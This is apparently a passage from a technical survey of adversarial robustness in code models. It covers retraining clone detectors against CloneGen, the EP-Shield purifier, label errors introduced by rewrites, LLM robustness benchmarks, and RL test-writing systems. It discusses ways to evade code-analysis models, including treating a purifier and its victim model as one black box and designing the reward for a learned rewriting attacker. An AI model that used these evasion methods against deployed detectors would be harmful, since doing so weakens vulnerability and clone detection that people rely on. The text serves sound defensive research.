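Zhang and colleagues retrained the three clone detectors they had attacked with CloneGen. They ran the random, genetic, MCMC and learned strategies again on the 52,000 original programs, then trained the detectors on the originals plus 13,000 rewritten programs from each strategy, a quarter of its output. The table gives F1 before and after retraining.

| Detector | Original programs | Genetic algorithm | Learned attacker |
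|---|---|---|---|
| TextLSTM | 0.991 → 0.995 | 0.666 → 0.952 | 0.502 → 0.941 |
| ASTNN | 0.977 → 0.979 | 0.592 → 0.879 | 0.530 → 0.867 |
| TBCCD | 0.990 → 0.983 | 0.739 → 0.949 | 0.863 → 0.872 |

After retraining, TextLSTM and ASTNN improved greatly on the learned attacker's programs, while TBCCD hardly changed. TBCCD's recall on these programs fell from 0.871 to 0.842, and its F1 rose only because false alarms dropped from about 148 to 90 per 1,000 true clone pairs. A shortage of examples can't fully explain this, because the genetic algorithm's programs made up the same share of the training data, and TBCCD's recall on those rose from 0.671 to 0.971.

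For ASTNN, Zhang and colleagues report that 13.2 per cent of the learned attacker's clones still evade detection. If the published scores are again averages over clones and non-clones, the share of clones that ASTNN misses fell from about 78 to about 22 per cent, which is a large improvement but still leaves more missed clones than the reported 13.2 per cent.

The test programs are new rewrites of the same 52,000 programs the detectors trained on, so a detector may recognise a rewrite partly because it has already seen the original.

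Zhang and colleagues also tested the detectors on programs altered without any search, by applying every available rewrite from a group of operators. For the group that adds junk code, rewrites constants and deletes print statements, average F1 rose from 0.742 to 0.945 after retraining. The detectors therefore learned to handle more than the combinations the four strategies had chosen, but again only with operators they had trained on.

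The learned attacker was not retrained against the hardened detectors. Its policy was trained to exploit the old TextLSTM, and a policy trained on the new one might find different weaknesses. The improvement from 0.502 to 0.941 therefore shows that TextLSTM can learn to resist attacks from one fixed policy, but it doesn't show that TextLSTM would withstand an attacker that adapts.

### Which attack gives the best training data?

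CloneGen's detectors trained on programs from all four strategies at once, so the experiment can't show whether the learned attacker's programs were more useful than randomly rewritten ones. This matters because the learned attacker took far longer to generate its programs.

There is some evidence that examples that take little computation to make can work as well as those that take more. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* compares training data from ALERT, CARROT and its own attack, GraphCodeAttack. To make the training data, GraphCodeAttack inserts up to five pieces of dead code without querying the target model. Models trained on this data were about as robust as those trained on ALERT's examples and more robust than those trained on CARROT's.

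Duan and colleagues found larger differences when they compared STRIKE with other attacks. They split each test set in two and attacked the first half to produce training data. If an attack failed on a program, they used the rewritten version that had come closest to succeeding. They then attacked the second half and kept the rewritten programs that succeeded as fixed test sets, one for each attack.

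A CodeGPT clone detector fine-tuned on STRIKE's programs classified between 90 and 96 per cent of the test programs correctly, whichever of the five attacks had produced them. One fine-tuned on BeamAttack's programs classified only 72 per cent correctly, even on BeamAttack's own test set. But the result depends on the model. With CodeT5, fine-tuning on ITGen's programs gave 95.7 per cent accuracy against BeamAttack, compared with 89.1 per cent for fine-tuning on STRIKE's.

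The results for vulnerability detection look less impressive when compared with random guessing, which would score about 50 per cent. On STRIKE's test set, models fine-tuned on STRIKE's programs averaged 68.6 per cent, compared with 55.4 for those fine-tuned on CODA's and 50.8 for those fine-tuned on ALERT's, which is no better than guessing. In summarisation, the choice of attack made little difference. On ALERT's test set, the average BLEU score was 13.6 after training on STRIKE's programs and 12.9 after training on ALERT's, both well below the score of about 20 on unchanged code.

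Performance on unchanged programs stayed about the same. Duan and colleagues say their method measures performance on fixed sets, not robustness over the full test distribution. The fine-tuned models were also trained on extra labelled programs from the first half of the test set, so some of the improvement could come from having more data. Fine-tuning a model on the same programs without rewriting them would show whether it does.

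### Cleaning the input instead

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and repair suspicious programs before passing them to it, a method called purification. Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) present one such system, EP-Shield, in *Evaluate-and-Purify*. It rates how natural a program's names are on a scale of 1 to 5, then replaces names that look out of place.

To train EP-Shield, researchers collected over 50,000 successful renaming attacks and had GPT-4 rate the names and suggest better ones. They kept about 46,000 suggestions that restored the victim model's correct answer, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on the ratings and the kept suggestions.

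In one example, an attacker renames variables in a function that converts four bytes to a floating-point number, and the victim model's summary becomes "Calculate the F256 value of two bits". EP-Shield gives the function clearer names, such as `mantissa` for `mant`, and the summary becomes "Calculate a float from four bytes".

The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CodeBERT that each defence undid, averaged over four renaming attacks.

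| Task | Adversarial fine-tuning | EP-Shield | GPT-4 as purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 89.3 | 98.8 | 96.7 |
| Vulnerability detection | 92.2 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| Summarisation | 74.7 | 91.1 | 92.0 |

EP-Shield's headline improvement over adversarial fine-tuning is much larger, about 83 percentage points. It comes from ALERT's attack on a CodeGPT clone detector, where EP-Shield undid 99.3 per cent of the successful attacks and fine-tuning undid only 15.6 per cent. The fine-tuned detector did far worse than random guessing, so it was still making mostly the same mistakes. Duan and colleagues' fine-tuned CodeGPT clone detectors did much better on old attacks, which suggests that the gap is due more to an unusually poor fine-tuning result than to EP-Shield.

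EP-Shield also worked against RNNS, a renaming attack that was not in its training data. In vulnerability detection, it undid 87 to 99.5 per cent of RNNS's successful attacks, compared with 66 to 82 per cent for adversarial fine-tuning.

These figures apply when the programs that need repair have already been identified. If the software repairs only programs that score 2 or less, it will also flag 4 to 9 per cent of ordinary programs, depending on the task, and miss some attacks. GPT-4 gave a score of 3 or more to 24 per cent of ALERT's successful attacks on CodeBERT summarisation and 43 per cent of BeamAttack's. GPT-4 could compare each changed program with the original, which a deployed filter can't do.

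Replacing names can't undo a change to a program's structure, so EP-Shield offers no obvious protection against CloneGen's loop conversions. Mu and colleagues tested it on attacks aimed at the unprotected model, but an attacker could treat EP-Shield and the victim model as a single black box and search for names that survive the repair. A reinforcement learning attacker could do this with its existing algorithm by computing the reward from the combined system's output.

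### When the label is wrong

If a rewrite changes a program's behaviour, adversarial training may teach the model a wrong label. For example, CloneGen's rule for deleting print statements can remove the line that outputs a program's answer, but the training data still labels the two versions as clones. Enough examples like this could teach a clone detector to ignore the difference.

In defect detection, a rewrite can introduce a real fault, for instance by changing `i < n` to `i <= n`. Training on the rewritten code with the label "harmless" teaches the model to miss the kind of fault it should detect.

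An ordinary test won't reveal the damage if its programs come from the same faulty rewriting rules. Suppose a test contains 1,000 rewritten pairs, all labelled as clones, but the rewriting broke 50 of them. A perfect detector rejects those 50 and gets a recall of 95 per cent, while one that has learned to accept them gets 100 per cent. Retraining would then raise the measured recall even though it made the model worse.

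This could have inflated CloneGen's results after retraining by an unknown amount, since its training and test programs were generated with the same 15 operators. The risk is smaller for STRIKE's vulnerability data, where nearly all the rewritten functions that Duan and colleagues could run kept their original verdict.

A developer can reduce the problem by compiling and running each rewritten program and adding it to the training data only if it behaves like the original. For functions that can't run on their own, training only on simple rewrites, such as consistent renaming of local variables, is safer, but the model will learn less about changes in structure.

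## Testing today's large language models

Most published success rates come from attacks on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and similar small models, each fine-tuned for one task. Many developers now use large general-purpose models instead and give them instructions in plain language. The switch changes what an attacker can observe, how much a test costs and how often the victim model makes mistakes.

### What changes for the attacker

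A fine-tuned defect detector returns a probability for each label. A large model usually returns only text, so the attacker may have to estimate its confidence by asking the same question many times. This works only for large changes in confidence. If a difference of two standard errors is clear enough, telling 97 per cent confidence from 71 per cent takes roughly 15 calls on each version of the program, and telling 97 from 95 per cent takes nearly 800. In practice, the attacker is close to having label-only access.

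Random outputs also create false successes. Suppose a model answers a question about a program correctly 90 per cent of the time, whatever the variables are called. An attacker who tries 20 renamings, with one call each, gets at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, even though no renaming had any effect. The tester can guard against this by asking five more times about each renamed program that got a wrong answer, and counting a success only if at least three of the new answers are wrong. The chance of a false success then falls to about 2 per cent.

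Testers also have to decide whether a free-form reply is right. Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026), in *SCRBench*, cap replies at 4,000 tokens and count any reply that their software can't parse as wrong, so a rewrite that merely makes the model's reasoning longer could look like a successful attack. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, instead accept a reply if any answer in it is correct. They also found that the prompt can make a large difference. On programs that crash, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error 15 per cent of the time with a standard prompt and 81 per cent once the prompt mentioned errors.

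Queries cost more too. Spiess and colleagues tried only ten changed inputs per program because of the expense, and training a policy takes far more feedback. A training run of 60,000 calls with replies of up to 4,000 tokens each could produce up to 240 million tokens. The provider may also replace the model before the policy saves as many queries as its training used.

Some large models can also run code. Renaming a variable doesn't change what a program outputs, so a model that runs the program can get its output right whatever the names are. Running the code helps less when the model has to describe a function's purpose or find a defect that the chosen inputs don't trigger, so misleading names could still cause errors in those tasks.

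### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

Judging whether two programs are functionally equivalent is close to clone detection, and results on it have improved a great deal. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) tested open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on rewritten Python programs. All but one did no better than simple measures of text overlap. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used harder pairs, some produced by compiler techniques. The best of 17 models, o3-mini, judged 78 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

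SCRBench again uses simple rewrites, adapted from Maveli and colleagues' set. Saghatchian and colleagues applied one to five of them to short Python programs. Five of the nine rewrites preserve the program's behaviour, including renaming, dead code and turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The other four change it, for instance by swapping `+` and `-`. Unit tests confirmed the effect of each rewrite, and half of the 4,500 test pairs were equivalent. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

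| Model | All pairs | One rewrite | Five rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7 | 98.9 | 91.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9 | 78.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5 | 58.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, basic prompt | 88.0 | 98.3 | 79.3 |

The first five rows use a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and includes one example. With the basic prompt, Qwen3 got about one in five pairs wrong after five rewrites. Asking it to reason removed nearly all of these errors, and the example made almost no difference. So an attack that works on a model when it answers immediately may fail when it reasons first.

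GPT-4.1-nano's result shows why the starting condition still matters. The model answered "no" to almost every pair, so it was right about only 11.6 per cent of the equivalent pairs but 99.3 per cent of the others. An attacker looking for missed clones would therefore seem to succeed nearly nine times out of ten. Testing the model on two identical copies first would show whether the rewriting contributed to these misses.

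The near-perfect scores don't establish that Qwen3 would resist an attack. SCRBench always renames a variable to the neutral `VAR_0`, and nobody searched for the rewrites that would do the most damage. The model also gets the original program for comparison, which a defect detector wouldn't. A correct verdict may not reflect much understanding, since Mistral-Small identified which rewrite had changed the program's behaviour in only 54 per cent of cases. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

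### Predicting a program's output

Spiess and colleagues gave 14 models small Python functions from the CRUXEval benchmark and asked what each function returns for a given input. They either renamed identifiers to common names from popular projects or changed the code's structure by swapping operands or branches, converting loops, or adding dead code. They ran the rewritten functions to check that their output had not changed.

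Most of the 11 open models gained or lost less than 5 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99.2 per cent to 95.8 after structural changes and to 98.4 after renaming. GPT-5.2 also started at 99.2 per cent but dropped to about 76 after either kind of change.

The rewriting itself may not have caused that drop. GPT-5.2 also fell to 76 per cent on unchanged functions with unchanged inputs when Spiess and colleagues added instructions about types and errors to the prompt. It scored near 99 per cent only when the program, input and prompt all matched the original benchmark. GPT-5.2 may have memorised answers to those exact questions, or something else may have differed between the runs.

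Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, report much larger drops, of up to 70 points. They tested nine models on CRUXEval and on LiveCodeBench, a set of 479 programs from programming contests. Loop unrolling, which moves the last one or two iterations of a loop to just after it, caused the largest drops. On the contest programs, it cut Gemini 3's score from 100 per cent to 29.6 per cent and GPT-5.2's from 97.1 per cent to 29.0 per cent.

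These drops may have little to do with robustness. The percentages appear to be shares of all programs in the benchmark, including those with no loop to unroll. Every model, strong or weak, kept between 24 and 33 per cent of its original score on both benchmarks. This would happen if roughly three in ten programs could be unrolled and the models handled those about as well as before.

Missing programs can't explain all of these results. After renaming, GPT-5.2 got 98.5 per cent of the contest programs right, so renaming must have been possible in nearly all of them, but Gemini 3 got only 68.1 per cent. The two studies' results on CRUXEval also differ on which model is sensitive to names.

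| Correct before and after renaming (%) | Spiess and colleagues | Orvalho and Kwiatkowska |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 → 75.8 | 86.0 → 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 99.2 → 98.4 | 76.8 → 66.2 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used random strings such as `eAJMfVcq` as names, asked for an explanation, and let most models try again after a wrong answer. The choice of names can't fully explain the different results, because the scores on unchanged functions already differ by 13 and 22 points. Until someone repeats the test with the same prompts and settings, there is no reliable figure for how much renaming lowers either model's score. Newer models have since replaced both.

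Results on other tasks and languages are consistent with the reported drops. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) reports that obfuscation makes models worse at predicting the output of Java code, based on 3,300 test cases from two benchmarks. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) report that rewritten code can also evade vulnerability detectors built on large language models.

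### Average errors and worst cases

The studies of equivalence and output prediction rewrite programs by fixed rules or at random. They measure how often an ordinary rewrite causes an error, but an attacker needs only one error-causing rewrite per program.

Spiess and colleagues' tests with changed inputs suggest how large the gap between average and worst-case error rates can be. GPT-5 Nano was right on 96.6 per cent of these inputs, but it was right on all ten inputs for only 82.8 per cent of the programs. A tester who could pick the worst of the ten would find an error in 17 per cent of programs, about five times the average error rate. These inputs aren't adversarial examples, because changing an input changes the correct answer, but rewrites can produce the same kind of gap.

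None of these experiments on equivalence or output prediction uses a learned attacker. CodeGeeX2, the largest victim model in the CARL experiments, is older than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Applying the success rates of CARL or CloneGen to a current frontier model would be a guess.

### Language models that learn to write tests

CloneGen's policy is a small network that chooses among 15 rewrites. A language model can also serve as the policy. Its action is then a piece of text, and training changes the probability of each token. Two recent systems, ATGEN and Code-A1, train adversaries this way, but these adversaries write tests that expose faulty programs instead of rewriting programs to mislead a model.

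In ATGEN, by Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), the policy receives a programming problem and a faulty solution C. It writes an input x and the output y that a correct program should return. The test succeeds if

C_gold(x) = y and C(x) ≠ y

where C_gold is a reference solution. The table compares this with a rewriting attack.

| | Rewriting attacker | Test writer |
|---|---|---|
| What it produces | A new version of the program | An input and its expected output |
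| What it attacks | A model that reads code | A program |
| What makes an attempt valid | The program's behaviour is unchanged | The expected output is correct |
| What a success reveals | An error by the model | A bug in the program |

ATGEN gives equal weight to rewards for predicting the correct expected output, exposing the bug and following the reply format. The reward for exposing the bug counts only if the expected output is correct. To keep the task difficult, another language model samples faulty solutions until one passes the policy's current test but fails the reference tests.

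On 911 faulty programs, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model wrote a successful test 14.4 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of bugs raised this to 34.0 per cent, and using ATGEN's changing bugs raised it to 37.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself. GPT-4-turbo, without special training, scored 23.4 per cent. On the hardest third of the bugs, ATGEN was barely ahead of GPT-4-turbo, at 21.1 against 20.1 per cent. However, Li and colleagues defined that third by how difficult the bugs were for ATGEN's own model before training, which puts ATGEN at a disadvantage.

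Code-A1, by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), trains two language models against each other. One writes solutions and earns more for passing tests. The other reads each solution and earns more for tests that it fails. The test writer's reward is

R = α × valid + (1 − α) × ½(pass_old − pass_new + 1)

where "valid" is the share of its tests that are valid, pass_new is the solution's pass rate on them, and pass_old is its pass rate on stored tests that earlier solutions failed. If all the new tests are valid and the solution passes 80 per cent of the old tests but 40 per cent of the new ones, then with α = 0.5 the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

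The reward has to include both difficulty and validity. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only difficulty, a combined score for the tests' accuracy and ability to find bugs fell from 7.1 to 3.9. When they rewarded only validity, the policy wrote trivial tests. With equal weights, the models that wrote solutions outperformed models trained on human-written tests by about one point or less on average. Code-A1 updates both models at every step, so each has to keep adapting to the other.

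Both systems need a reference solution for every training problem, so neither is label-free. An attacker that rewrites existing programs could do without one, since the original program already shows what the rewritten one should do.

### Adapting the design to rewriting

ATGEN and Code-A1 both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt's advantage is

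A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a policy writes eight versions of a program, and two mislead the victim model and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from that program.

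Every attempt would take at least one call to the victim. Code-A1 trained on 9,688 problems, and eight rewrites for each of that many programs would take about 77,500 calls per pass, not counting repeated calls to rule out random errors. ATGEN and Code-A1 don't need these calls, because they attack short programs that run in a sandbox.

The reward would also need to change. If a rewriting policy earned separate points for preserving behaviour and for misleading the victim, it could earn the points for preserving behaviour by returning every program unchanged. A safer design would reward the policy only when the victim errs on a rewritten program that passes the behaviour check.
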